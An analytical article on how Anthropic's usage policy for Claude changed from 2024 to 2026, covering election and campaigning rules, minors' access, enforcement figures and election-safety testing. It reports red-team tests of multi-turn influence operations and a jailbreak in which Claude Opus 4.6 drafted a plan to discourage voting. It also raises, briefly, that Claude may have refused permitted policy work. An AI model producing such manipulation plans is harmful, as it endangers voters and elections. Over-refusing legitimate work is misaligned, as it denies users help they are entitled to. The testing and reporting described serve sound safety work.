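# Anthropic's May 2024 usage policy revision: election rules and minors' access to Claude

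## What Anthropic announced in May 2024

On May 10, 2024, Anthropic announced new rules for the use of its AI model, Claude, in a blog post titled "Updating our Usage Policy". The rules took effect on June 6. They spelled out Anthropic's ban on political campaigning and lobbying and combined it with a ban on election interference. Anthropic narrowed the political rule in September 2025 and again in November 2026. The 2024 rules also let other companies offer products built on Claude to minors (anyone under 18) if those companies added safeguards. The guidelines for such products are still in force.

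### Claude and the products built on it

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) describes the company as "an AI safety and research company". Claude is a language model that writes responses to typed requests, such as requests for an explanation, a translation, a speech or computer code.

People can use Claude through a first-party app, which Anthropic itself offers, such as the website Claude.ai, or through a third-party app, which belongs to another organisation. Third-party apps send requests to Claude through an API (application programming interface), which eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, describes as a way to integrate Claude into other apps and websites. A pupil could use a homework tutor that runs on Claude without opening an account with Anthropic.

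The distinction between Claude.ai and third-party apps matters most for age. The consumer terms of February 2024 required users of Claude.ai to be at least 18, or older where local law set a higher age. Third-party apps sign up their own users, and Anthropic has no direct dealings with them. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, describes the same division in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). The review says that Claude's own app is restricted to adults, who report their own age, and that Anthropic also licenses Claude to other companies.

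### What gives a usage policy its force

A usage policy binds people because they accept it as part of a contract. Anthropic had two such contracts in early 2024.

Individuals agreed to the consumer terms, which included the usage rules. If Anthropic believed someone had broken the terms, it could end that person's access without notice and owed no refund on a subscription. Businesses that used the API agreed instead to Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), which included the same rules and required each business to make "reasonable efforts" to see that its customers and end users followed them. A business also had to answer Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about how it used Claude, and to defend Anthropic against outsiders' lawsuits over uses that broke the rules. Anthropic could suspend the whole business if it reasonably believed that one of the business's users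 was in breach.

So Anthropic has only indirect control over people who use Claude through a third-party app. It can put pressure on the company that runs the app, which has to pass the rules on to its users. For example, the information company Thomson Reuters hosts a copy of Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) marked "Exhibit F", a label typical of contract attachments.

Most of the penalties restrict access. Anthropic's September 2023 policy listed a warning, a change to the user's safety settings, and suspension. In June 2024, Anthropic wrote that it might "throttle, suspend, or terminate" access (throttling limits how much someone can use the service). It also made its Trust and Safety Team responsible for detecting violations. For content that exploits or abuses children, Anthropic said in both texts that it would also notify the authorities where appropriate.

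### The new text

Plushcap, a site that summarises companies' blog posts, counted 685 words in the May post. According to its summary, Anthropic presented the update as clarifying which uses it allowed, and announced the rules on elections and minors alongside changes on high-risk uses and biometric data. The policy itself gives a fuller picture, especially when compared with the one it replaced.

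Anthropic renamed its Acceptable Use Policy the Usage Policy, though it kept the old name as an alternative. The larger change was to the structure. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) contained seven groups of prohibited content that applied to everyone and a separate list of seven uses forbidden to businesses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) replaced both lists with a single set of Universal Usage Standards, with twelve headings that apply to individuals, developers and businesses. The rules for everyone now included political campaigning, which had previously been on the business list with items such as social scoring (rating people by their trustworthiness or behaviour) and decisions about parole.

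The policy applied to everybody, but Anthropic reserved the right to adapt the restrictions in contracts with certain government customers to fit the customer's mission and legal powers, if it judged the safeguards adequate.

After the universal standards came a list of high-risk uses, which Anthropic permitted on conditions. In 2023 the conditions had covered businesses giving consumers legal, medical or financial advice. The 2024 list was longer:

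- legal guidance and decisions with legal implications
- healthcare, though not general wellness advice on matters such as sleep or exercise
- insurance underwriting, claims and coverage
- finance, including investment advice and loan approvals
- employment and housing
- academic testing, accreditation and admissions
- journalism and other media content that a business generates and publishes automatically

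When Claude was used in these fields, a qualified professional had to review any material for consumers or the general public, and any decision about an individual, before it went out or became final. Anthropic "strongly encouraged" the same review for other work in these fields. Any business using Claude in these fields also had to tell its customers or end users that it was using Anthropic's services to help inform its advice or decisions.

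The revision appears to loosen the rules on credit, jobs and housing. In 2023 Anthropic prohibited businesses from using Claude to make automated decisions about whether a person qualified for a loan, a job or a home. In 2024 it allowed such decisions under certain conditions. The practical difference may have been small, since the older ban covered only automated decisions and the newer rule required a human reviewer.

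The last part of the policy concerned disclosure. Customer-facing chatbots and products that let minors interact directly with Claude through the API had to make clear to users that they were dealing with an AI system. Organisations that gave minors this access also had to follow separate Anthropic guidelines, which list safeguards such as age verification and content filtering.

The disclosure requirements were only partly new, although Anthropic's help-centre article *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)* called them new. The 2023 policy already required businesses to tell outside customers that a chatbot was an AI. The 2024 revision added a specific mention of products for minors and lengthened the list of high-risk fields in which a business had to disclose its use of Claude. The article, which summarises the "key changes" for users, mentions neither elections nor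 minors.

Plushcap also says that more countries could use Anthropic's products, but nothing in the policy text quite matches this. The closest change is to the exceptions for law enforcement, which Plushcap may be loosely describing. In 2023 Anthropic allowed American law enforcement agencies to use Claude for office tasks and missing-person cases, and in 2024 it dropped the restriction to American agencies.

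### An old rule on elections

The ban on campaigning was at least eight months old when the new policy took effect. In its September 2023 policy, Anthropic barred businesses from creating "targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums" and from engaging in "political advocacy or lobbying". Anthropic didn't define either phrase. A separate rule for all users covered disinformation campaigns and coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning groups of accounts that hide who runs them.

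Anthropic drew public attention to the ban on February 16, 2024, in *Preparing for global elections in 2024*. More than half of the world's population was due to vote that year, and the company had been preparing since July 2023. As examples, it said that candidates could not use Claude to build chatbots that pretended to be them, and that nobody could use it for targeted political campaigns.

The rest of the February post covered testing and voting information. Anthropic's testers asked Claude about candidates and election administration, and tried prompts that broke the rules, such as requests for voter-suppression tactics. Automated tests measured whether Claude treated candidates and topics evenly, how often it refused harmful election queries and how well it resisted producing disinformation or profiles of voters. Anthropic did not want people to rely on Claude at all for practical questions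 about voting, because it did not retrain the model often enough to keep up with particular elections. It planned a pop-up offering American users a link to TurboVote, a service of the nonpartisan organisation Democracy Works.

Anthropic has described its May change to this rule in more than one way. In an update dated May 28, 2024, at the foot of the February post, it wrote that the new policy gave "greater clarity" on the definitions of lobbying and campaigning. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), published on October 8, also refers to clarity. But Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024), a review published on December 12, after the American presidential election, says the company "expanded" its policies in May to address influence campaigns, voter targeting, impersonation and election interference.

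Both descriptions have some support in the texts. "Clarity" fits the campaigning and lobbying rules, where Anthropic replaced undefined phrases with specific acts such as soliciting votes or donations. "Expanded" fits the new explicit bans on spreading false information about voting procedures and on obstructing the count. It also fits the move from the business list to the universal one. Read literally, the 2024 rule barred a private person from writing a campaign leaflet with Claude, which the 2023 rule had not. Anthropic may not have seen that as a change, since it had already written in February that it didn't allow "anyone" to run targeted campaigns.

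Unlike the other items on the December list, voter targeting has no separate entry in the election rules of June 6, 2024, although the 2023 ban was expressly about targeted campaigns. Anthropic instead addressed targeting under misinformation, where it prohibited misleading content aimed at specific groups.

### A new permission for minors

By contrast, the update loosened the rules for minors. According to Website Planet's news report *Anthropic Defines Rules for Kids To Use Its AI*, Anthropic had not previously allowed its customers to open Claude to anyone under 18. The report quoted Anthropic's reason for the change, which was that in certain cases AI tools could offer "significant benefits to younger users".

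The earlier prohibition is harder to find in the contracts. The 2023 policy had strict rules against content that exploits children but no rule on children as users. The commercial terms of January 2024, which governed businesses using the API, had no clause on minors either. The age limit of 18 was in the consumer terms, which covered Claude.ai and individuals' API keys. Website Planet's account may well be right about how Anthropic treated its business customers, but a company that read only the 2023 policy and the commercial terms would not have found a ban on serving teenagers. From June 2024, Anthropic explicitly allowed businesses to serve minors under certain conditions, though Claude.ai itself stayed closed to them.

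Minors' access made the headlines. Website Planet put "Kids" in its title and spent most of its report on the safeguards for minors, with only one sentence on elections and misinformation. BTW Media's *Anthropic Tech opens AI to kids, safeguards apply* (2024), dated May 13, also led with minors' access. Two trade outlets are a small sample, but their emphasis is easy to understand, since opening technology to children is more newsworthy than restating a ban on campaigning.

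### The versions since

Anthropic has revised the policy several times since 2023. In a report on the latest revision, Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, gives the five effective dates in the document's version history:

- September 15, 2023: the Acceptable Use Policy, with campaigning and lobbying among the forbidden business uses.
- June 6, 2024: the renamed Usage Policy, which Anthropic had announced on May 10.
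- June 26, 2024: another version, only twenty days later.
- September 15, 2025: a version in which Anthropic narrowed the political rule to deception, disruption of democratic processes, and voter and campaign targeting.
- November 12, 2026: the current version, without the separate ban on personalized targeting (tailoring political messages to individual voters from profiles or data about them).

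The list probably leaves out some early drafts or editions, because the Thomson Reuters copy of the September 2023 text is labeled "Version 1.4". Anthropic gave about a month's notice of the last two revisions. It announced the 2025 version on August 15 of that year, in *Usage policy update* (2025), and the 2026 version on October 8.

Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* keeps much of the 2024 structure. It still opens with Universal Usage Standards, followed by high-risk uses, which no longer include automated journalism. A third part, now called Additional Use Case Guidelines, requires disclosure that a chatbot is an AI and sets requirements for products serving minors. Rijo points out that the threshold for enforcement has dropped. In 2024 and 2025 Anthropic reserved the right to act if it *learned* of a violation, and since November 2026 it has needed only to *suspect* one, though a warning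 is again among the possible responses.

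## How the ban on political campaigning was written and then narrowed

Anthropic has changed the title of the political section of its Usage Policy with each major revision. In June 2024 the title was "Do Not Create Political Campaigns or Interfere in Elections". In September 2025 it became "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes or Engage in Targeted Campaign Activities", and since November 2026 it has been "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes". Anthropic first banned all political campaigning, then only targeted campaigning, and now no longer bans campaigning in itself.

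### The five prohibitions of June 2024

Anthropic listed five prohibited uses in the 2024 section. The first was using Claude to "promote or advocate for a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", and the examples were soliciting votes, money or public support for a political entity. The rule applied whether or not the content was true or an election was near, and however many people would receive it. Read literally, it stopped a columnist from using Claude to argue for a carbon tax, and a residents' group from using it for a leaflet against a new road. Anthropic didn't explain what made an issue political.

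The next category was lobbying, which Anthropic defined as trying to "actively influence the decisions of government officials, legislators, or regulatory agencies" on legislation, regulation or policy. The definition included writing directly to officials and campaigning to sway public opinion on a specific law. The rule had no exception for unpaid citizens. A tenant who wanted help with a letter to a city council member about rent rules was lobbying under this wording, and so was a charity that sent accurate comments on a draft regulation.

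Users could still ask Claude to explain a bill or set out the arguments on both sides, since neither task promotes a position. It was harder to tell whether the rule covered work in between, such as a policy paper that ends with a recommendation to a ministry. Anthropic seems to have made the rule broad deliberately, since its October 2024 summary again said that Claude could not be used to promote "a specific candidate, party or issue".

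The remaining three prohibitions were about deceit and disruption. One covered campaigns that use false or misleading information to discredit people, groups or institutions, including non-political ones such as a smear campaign against a company. It didn't cover an accurate attack on a candidate's voting record, though the ban on advocacy probably would have.

Anthropic also prohibited inciting, glorifying or facilitating the disruption of elections, for example by targeting voting machines or obstructing the counting or certification of votes. The rule therefore covered praise for such acts as well as practical help. The section on critical infrastructure also prohibited breaking into voting machines.

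The fifth prohibition covered false or misleading information about election laws, procedures, security, candidates and how to take part. Its final words, "or discouraging participation in an election", could refer only to falsehoods that keep people from voting, or to any attempt to keep people from voting, including an honest call for a boycott.

### Truthful advocacy becomes permissible

On September 15, 2025, Anthropic ended its general bans on campaigning and lobbying. When it announced the change a month earlier, it said it had thought a broad ban appropriate because the risks AI-generated content posed to democratic processes were unknown. It said it still took those risks seriously, but users had told it that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. It would now restrict only uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that involved voter and campaign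 targeting.

The complaint about political writing follows directly from the 2024 wording. The link is less obvious for policy research and civic education, since neither has to promote anything. Users may have avoided permitted work because they couldn't tell where advocacy began, or Claude may have refused it, but Anthropic didn't say which.

A commenter quoted all eight of the new election rules in *why is anthropic is okay with being used for disinformation*, a thread on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning. Most of the rules concerned deception. Lobbying was now prohibited only if it used false or fabricated information. Anthropic also clarified the rule against discouraging participation by limiting it to deception and intimidation, so an honest call for a boycott was allowed.

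Personalized targeting was the main exception to this approach. Anthropic prohibited "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data", whether or not the messages were true. The reason was presumably privacy, since Anthropic had written in August that it wanted to prohibit "misleading or invasive" activity, and a truthful message could only be invasive. Anthropic didn't say how personal a message had to be. The ban clearly covered a letter that differed for each recipient, but it may not have covered a letter to everyone over 65 in one district.

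Anthropic also prohibited "systematic vote solicitation that could undermine election integrity", an even vaguer phrase. All campaigns solicit votes systematically, and the text had no test for when this would undermine an election.

### The end of the targeting ban

Anthropic announced the next revision on October 8, 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes were meant to clarify existing rules. The company had seen state media outlets, propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Its existing rules against this were spread across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation, and it gathered them in a new section on deceptive campaigns that applies to both political and commercial activity.

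In the new section, Anthropic prohibits:

- fake people, accounts, media outlets or organisations that mislead others about who is speaking or how widely a view is held
- hiding who sponsored content that is meant to influence the public or officials
- spreading content through seemingly independent outlets to conceal its common source
- planting content with a misleading origin where search engines and AI systems look for answers
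- building or maintaining tools for deceptive campaigns
- selling any of this as a service, or raising money for it

Under the last two items, suppliers such as political consultants and software firms can now break the rule without running a deceptive campaign themselves. The 2025 election section didn't mention suppliers.

The election section shrank from eight items to five. Anthropic removed the ban on personalized targeting, as Rijo reported. It also removed the phrase about systematic vote solicitation and the separate item on dishonest lobbying, although it still prohibits false information about policies. The rule on impersonation became more specific and prohibits using Claude for content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official, election authority, campaign or news outlet.

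Anthropic described this part of the revision as "refocusing" the elections section, and said it has refined its political restrictions in every version of the policy so that people can use its models appropriately. In 2025, Anthropic stopped treating political persuasion as a problem in itself. Dropping the targeting ban extends that reasoning to personalized persuasion.

The new text took effect on November 12, nine days after the November 3 midterm elections, so the targeting ban still applied to campaigns in those elections until voting was over.

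### One campaign under three texts

Suppose a candidate's staff want Claude to do three jobs. The first is to write a truthful fundraising email for their whole mailing list. The second is to tailor messages to individual voters using a voter file, which lists registered voters with details such as their addresses and the elections they voted in. The third is to create a network of fake supporters to praise the candidate on social media.

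| Job | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful fundraising email | Prohibited | Allowed, but unclear for automated bulk email that doesn't disclose the use of AI | Allowed, with the same uncertainty |
| Messages tailored from a voter file | Prohibited as campaigning | Prohibited as personalized targeting | No specific ban, but unclear which data the campaign may use |
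| Network of fake supporters | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited, as is building or selling the tools for it |

The uncertainty about the email comes from a rule in both later texts against automated messages, sent to voters at scale, that "conceal their artificial origin". The rule plainly covers a robot caller that pretends to be a volunteer. It's less clear whether it covers an email that Claude drafts, a staff member approves and the candidate signs. The approval arguably means the message isn't automated, but the recipients still don't learn that an AI wrote it. A campaign could probably resolve this by adding a line of disclosure at the bottom.

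It is less clear whether the voter file may be used. The current policy prohibits violating privacy law and using private information, such as non-public contact details, without permission. It also prohibits compiling profiles of people for third parties without those people's agreement, but only "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". Truthful targeting is no longer a prohibited use, so that rule doesn't seem to prohibit compiling profiles for that purpose.

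Two of the surveillance rules might restrict how campaigns target voters. Anthropic prohibits targeting or tracking people without their consent by monitoring their online activities or associations, including by analysing data already collected. A campaign that added browsing records to its voter file could break this rule. Anthropic also bars users from rating people on their "social behavior" without notice or consent, which might cover scores for how likely someone is to vote. Messages based only on public registration records look much less likely to break either rule.

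A small change to the example shows that the rules didn't loosen steadily. Suppose a nonpartisan group wants to use the voter file to remind people where their polling place is. The 2024 text didn't clearly ban this, because a reminder doesn't promote a candidate or a position. The 2025 text may have prohibited it as "vote targeting". The 2026 text appears to allow it again, as long as the group follows the rules on privacy and disclosure.

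### How the press described the revisions

News outlets agreed that the 2025 revision relaxed the rules. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* said the company had "eased up" by replacing blanket prohibitions on all political content with narrower ones. That slightly overstates the old rule, which banned campaigning and lobbying but not neutral discussion of politics.

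Accounts of the 2026 revision differ. On the day of the announcement, Shanklin's (2026) *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* led with a new rule against abusing AI models, and its summary line added that Anthropic was "tightening its election policy ahead of the midterms". Rijo, who writes for the marketing industry, instead reported that campaigns no longer faced a blanket ban on personalized targeting. In Rijo's view, the policy now focuses more on deception and less on particular business models.

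Both accounts are partly right. Anthropic added detail to the rules on deception, though it considers most of this a clarification, and it removed a restriction on honest campaigns. "Ahead of the midterms" is accurate for the announcement but not for the date the rules took effect.

Anthropic gave targeting little prominence before the vote. Its *election safeguards update* summarized the prohibited election uses of Claude: deceptive campaigns, fake digital content, voter fraud, interference with voting systems and misleading information about voting. The summary left out personalized targeting, although the ban on it was still in force.

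According to the same update, three civil society groups were helping Anthropic review how its models handle free expression, including in conversations about politics: the Collective Intelligence Project, the Foundation for American Innovation, and The Future of Free Speech, which is based at Vanderbilt University. The review concerns the models' responses and is separate from the rules on how campaigns may use Claude.

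### OpenAI's different line

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has kept a ban that Anthropic dropped. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, published on the website Tech Policy Press in June 2026, Bernard (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had similar prohibitions on deceptive uses, but that OpenAI also prohibited "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Bernard thought this was a response to worries about microtargeting, or aiming messages at small groups or individuals.

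Bernard also noticed that OpenAI's formal policy banned any use for political campaigning, while its election statement suggested that campaigns could use its products for other work. OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* resolves this mismatch by defining political campaigning as generating or distributing messaging at scale. Campaign staff may use ChatGPT to prepare internal memos, analyse data, brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver. They may not use it to produce campaign emails, texts or social media posts at scale, or to run a chatbot that talks to voters.

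OpenAI is now much stricter than Anthropic on targeting. It prohibits individualized or segmented campaign messages, even when a human reviews them before they go out, and using its services to work out which voter or donor should receive which message. The campaign in the example therefore couldn't use ChatGPT for any of its three jobs, assuming its mailing list is large enough for the fundraising email to count as scaled.

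OpenAI says on its help page that its limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments "more time to adapt to AI". Anthropic also began with caution about unknown effects, but later decided that its ban burdened legitimate users too much. OpenAI reduced that burden in another way, by permitting a campaign's internal work and restricting what reaches voters.

Each approach has a weakness. OpenAI's rule blocks an honest newsletter from a small campaign that can't afford a writer. Since November, Anthropic's rule has allowed a well-funded campaign to send every voter a different truthful message that stresses whatever that voter is most likely to respond to. Voters can then come away with very different pictures of the same candidate.

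The two companies' policies diverged further shortly before the midterms. Twelve days after Anthropic announced the end of its targeting ban, OpenAI reaffirmed its own rule in an October 20 update to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). OpenAI also continued to refuse political advertising.

Other AI companies' election policies vary widely. Bernard reports that the search company Perplexity prohibits use for political campaigns, while xAI has no clear election policies and its chatbot will reportedly endorse candidates. Bernard was also surprised that Anthropic still openly used the word "misinformation" when conservatives were accusing AI companies of bias. In the November text, Anthropic renamed its "misinformation" section "disinformation".

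### Could a government contract permit disinformation?

Anthropic reserves the right to adapt all of these rules in contracts with certain government customers. The clause seems to date from June 6, 2024, rather than from the June 26 version, because it is already in the archived text that Anthropic labels June 6. The current policy has the same wording.

The clause covers the whole Usage Policy, including the election and disinformation rules. This led to a dispute in the LessWrong thread *why is anthropic is okay with being used for disinformation*. The critic who started it, an EU citizen, was writing during a conflict between Anthropic and the US Department of War. Anthropic's two reported red lines in that conflict were mass domestic surveillance and AI that makes final targeting decisions without a human. The critic concluded that Anthropic would give way on everything else, including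 disinformation. The critic pointed to the precedent of a US military campaign that spread vaccine misinformation in the Philippines, and feared that the military might next try to turn European opinion towards giving up Greenland.

Another commenter objected that both the Usage Policy and Anthropic's page on government exceptions prohibit disinformation. In the passage they disagreed about, Anthropic writes that "for example" it may allow carefully selected government entities to carry out foreign intelligence analysis. It adds that all its other restrictions remain, including the one on disinformation campaigns.

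The commenter read the second sentence as a general promise that the ban on disinformation would stay, whatever exceptions Anthropic made for governments. The critic thought that "for example" limited both sentences, which would mean that Anthropic was describing one kind of agreement, in which disinformation is ruled out, and had promised nothing about any others.

The commenter's reading is more natural, since a company that wanted to keep this option open would have little reason to single out disinformation as a restriction that remains. But the critic is right that the wording doesn't exclude other agreements, and the Usage Policy clause leaves the matter to Anthropic's judgment.

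The argument from the red lines is weaker because, as the commenter pointed out, a company can refuse something without calling it a red line. The two red lines Anthropic named may also have been just the points on which it and the department disagreed. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence of a contract that allows disinformation. The contracts would settle the question, but the critic says they are secret.

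## What is known about enforcement of the election rules

Most of the public evidence on how Anthropic enforces its election rules comes from Anthropic. The company took about 100 enforcement actions over elections in 2024. In October 2026 it estimated that about 0.002% of US conversations on Claude.ai broke the rules, based on roughly five conversations in its sample. Outsiders have tested what Claude will write, but they can't see which accounts Anthropic warns or bans, or how many violations it misses.

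### How Anthropic looks for violations

Anthropic starts with classifiers, automated systems that flag conversations likely to break a rule. In October 2024, Anthropic said that it used human review to audit its automated systems, but it did not say how many flagged conversations a person reads. It also has a threat intelligence team that investigates coordinated abuse, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). Such a team can catch abuse that a classifier would miss, such as one customer requesting hundreds of friendly comments about a candidate under different names, because each request looks harmless by itself.

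Anthropic's options for handling a violation depend on how the person reaches Claude. Anthropic said that on Claude.ai it used "prompt modifications", which presumably means adding instructions to the text Claude receives, so that the conversation can continue without the prohibited content. It audited what business customers of its API used Claude for. For customers who get Claude through Amazon Web Services or Google Cloud, Anthropic worked with the cloud company to detect election-related harm. It suspended accounts only "in some extreme cases".

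The September 2025 revision probably made the election rules harder to enforce. Under the 2024 text, a fundraising email was itself a violation, so a classifier only had to recognise it. Most of the later rules prohibit deception, which often happens after the conversation ends. For example, users may have Claude write a letter praising a candidate and sign it themselves, but they break the rules if they post the same letter under fifty invented names.

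That may be one reason why Anthropic lowered its threshold for action in November 2026 from knowledge of a violation to suspicion of one. Rijo reports that it also added limiting access to its list of possible responses, and distinguished blocked answers from violations. The 2025 text said that Anthropic might block or modify Claude's output "when inputs violate our Usage Policy", whereas the new text says a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". A historian whose questions about voter suppression trigger a block has therefore not necessarily broken any rule. Customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted safeguards, but the policy names no such program for political work.

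### About 100 actions in 2024

In December 2024, Anthropic reported about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide over the previous year. They included warnings and, for some repeat violators, bans. Anthropic didn't say how many there were of each, so the total doesn't show how severe the penalties were. It also didn't estimate how many violations it had missed, which it could have done by having people read a random sample of conversations that its systems had not flagged.

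The number looks very low for such a broad ban in a busy election year, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many people broke the rules. Perhaps Claude refused most prohibited requests and Anthropic saw no need to go further. Anthropic may also have enforced the ban more narrowly than it wrote it, or missed most violations.

In a separate analysis, Anthropic used Clio, an automated tool that sorts conversations into general topics, to study use of Claude.ai around the US presidential election. In about two-thirds of the election-related conversations, users asked Claude to explain political systems, policies and events, or to analyse data such as voting patterns. Smaller groups of users wanted translations of election information or teaching material about democracy. A small proportion of the conversations broke the Usage Policy, mainly through political campaigning.

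So the most common violation in the American sample was a kind that Anthropic has largely permitted since September 2025. Some of those conversations might still break the later rules, since Anthropic didn't say whether the campaign material was truthful. Even so, a fall in violations after 2025 would be partly due to the new definition.

Anthropic considered the risk of abuse low in 2024 for two further reasons. Claude talks to one person at a time, so a false story can't spread among its users as it would in a social media feed. Claude also produced only text, so it couldn't make deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). Users can copy Claude's text onto any social network, however, which weakens the first reason.

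Anthropic also continued the testing it had described in February, with outside experts helping in more than a dozen rounds. It ran regular tests before elections in India, South Africa, Mexico, the United Kingdom, France and the European Union. During the American election period, it tested daily against false stories. When the French government called a snap election in the summer, Claude had no information about it because its training data ended in April. In response, Anthropic told users more clearly when Claude's training data ends.

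### The tests of April 2026

Anthropic published more detailed results for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on April 24, 2026. It tested them on 600 prompts it had written to resemble how people talk to Claude about elections. Claude was supposed to decline the 300 harmful prompts, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and help with the 300 legitimate ones. Opus responded appropriately to all 600, and Sonnet to 99.8%, or all but about one.

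The legitimate half included requests to create campaign content. In 2024, writing a campaign leaflet would have helped a user break the rules, so the model should have refused. In the 2026 test, that refusal would have counted as a mistake. The results therefore can't show whether enforcement improved between the two elections, because the rules had changed.

A perfect score on 600 prompts is good evidence that Claude handles ordinary requests well, but weaker evidence of how it handles people who try to get around the rules. Anthropic used a harder test for that, simulating influence operations in multi-turn conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics people use to manipulate opinion, such as fake personas or fabricated content. Opus responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 90%.

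Those failure rates are more worrying than they look, because a real operator can try again. If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be about 46%. At 10% per attempt, it would be about 65%. Real attempts aren't independent, and an operator who keeps trying also gives the classifiers more to flag. Anthropic says it also monitors the models in use and adds standing instructions to reduce election abuse, so the test results don't measure the whole defence.

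Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and carry out a multi-step influence operation without a person prompting each step. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to test the models' capabilities, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another new model, completed more than half of the tasks. Anthropic thought both would still need substantial human direction.

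Together, the two results suggest that Anthropic can no longer rely on its best models being bad at this work. It has to rely more on the models' refusals and on monitoring, and will have to rely on them even more as the models improve.

Two other tests in the same post measured the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic tested whether Claude engages equally well with prompts from across the political spectrum, and Opus scored 95% and Sonnet 96%. It also tested whether Claude searches the web when someone asks about the midterms. Opus did so 92% of the time and Sonnet 95%. Anthropic has published the data for the political bias test so that others can repeat it, but it announced no similar release of the 600 election prompts.

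### Five conversations in 250,000

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, published on October 14, 2026, reports on 250,000 real conversations from a single week. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, and made requests that broke the election rules in about 0.002%.

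The percentages refer to all US conversations on Claude.ai, the great majority of which had nothing to do with politics. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) describes the sample as a random selection of US consumer conversations from September 21 to 27. In that sample, 0.002% is about five conversations. About 1,275 conversations were about elections or voting, so if all five violations were among them, roughly one election conversation in 250 broke the rules, which is still rare but a much higher rate than 0.002%.

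A count of five is also too small to give a precise estimate. By the usual statistical methods, five violations in 250,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.0006% and 0.005%. EconoTimes notes that the 0.01% for voting advice was the upper end of Anthropic's 95% confidence interval, the range that probably contains the true rate. If Anthropic reported violations the same way, the sample could have contained just one rather than five.

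The sample also left out the API, which anyone wanting to produce political messages in bulk would naturally choose, and it covered only one country. Anthropic counted requests that broke the rules whether or not Claude complied, so the figure doesn't measure how often the safeguards worked.

Late September was also early in the campaign, and interest in the election grew quickly afterwards. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), published on December 3. The measurements from the two election years differ in what they cover:

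| Period | What Anthropic measured | Share about elections |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 overall | Use of all its products | Under 0.5% |
| Weeks before the 2024 US election | Use of all its products | Just over 1% |
| September 21–27, 2026 | US conversations on Claude.ai | About 0.51% |
| November 3, 2026 | US conversations on Claude.ai | More than 5% |

Anthropic says that misuse "remained rare" during the midterms. If violations had grown in proportion to election conversations, they would have reached about 0.02% of US conversations on Election Day. There is no particular reason to think they grew that much, since much of the extra traffic probably came from voters with practical questions. Anthropic found that most people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue. They were much more likely to ask for help choosing how to vote, which the rules allow,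 in obscure contests such as judicial races or ballot measures.

### Influence operations

A rate per conversation is a poor measure of organised manipulation, because a small group can do a lot with a few accounts. In October 2026, OpenAI found that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). A random sample of ChatGPT's traffic would include few, if any, of those conversations.

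Anthropic reports on influence operations separately. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that its threat intelligence team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report includes seven kinds of harm, among them influence operations, hacking, fraud and surveillance, and those behind the cases include state propaganda institutions. Anthropic says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) called the report the company's most detailed account of misuse so far, with cases tied to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen.

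The threat report is good evidence that Anthropic finds and stops some serious operations. It can't show what share of operations Anthropic finds, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. Some influence operations also aren't about elections. For example, a propaganda office may want to improve its government's image abroad without mentioning any vote.

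The influence cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved a Mythos-class model, although Mythos Preview was one of the two models that did best in the April test of autonomous operations. The real cases so far therefore don't show what people might do with the most capable models.

### What outsiders have tested

The most direct outside challenge to Anthropic's results came two weeks before the midterms, when *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced a detailed plan for a social media operation to discourage Americans from voting. It did so after a long conversation. This was a jailbreak, in which a user persuades a model to do something it would normally refuse.

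One success isn't enough to estimate a failure rate, and Opus 4.6 is older than the model Anthropic tested in April. But the result fits Anthropic's finding that Claude is less reliable over several turns than on single prompts. It also shows that a person without a propaganda office could get this far. Carrying out the plan would still have taken people and money, and Anthropic might have caught the operation at that stage.

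Ahmed's article also describes tests by the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute. Between February and August 2026, its researchers asked popular chatbots about common election falsehoods, such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. The chatbots consistently disputed these claims. But most of them couldn't recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had created the material themselves. Ahmed writes that the researchers ran further tests in October and still found significant flaws in the safeguards. The findings about fake images mainly concern products that generate pictures, so they are of little use in judging how Anthropic enforces its rules on text.

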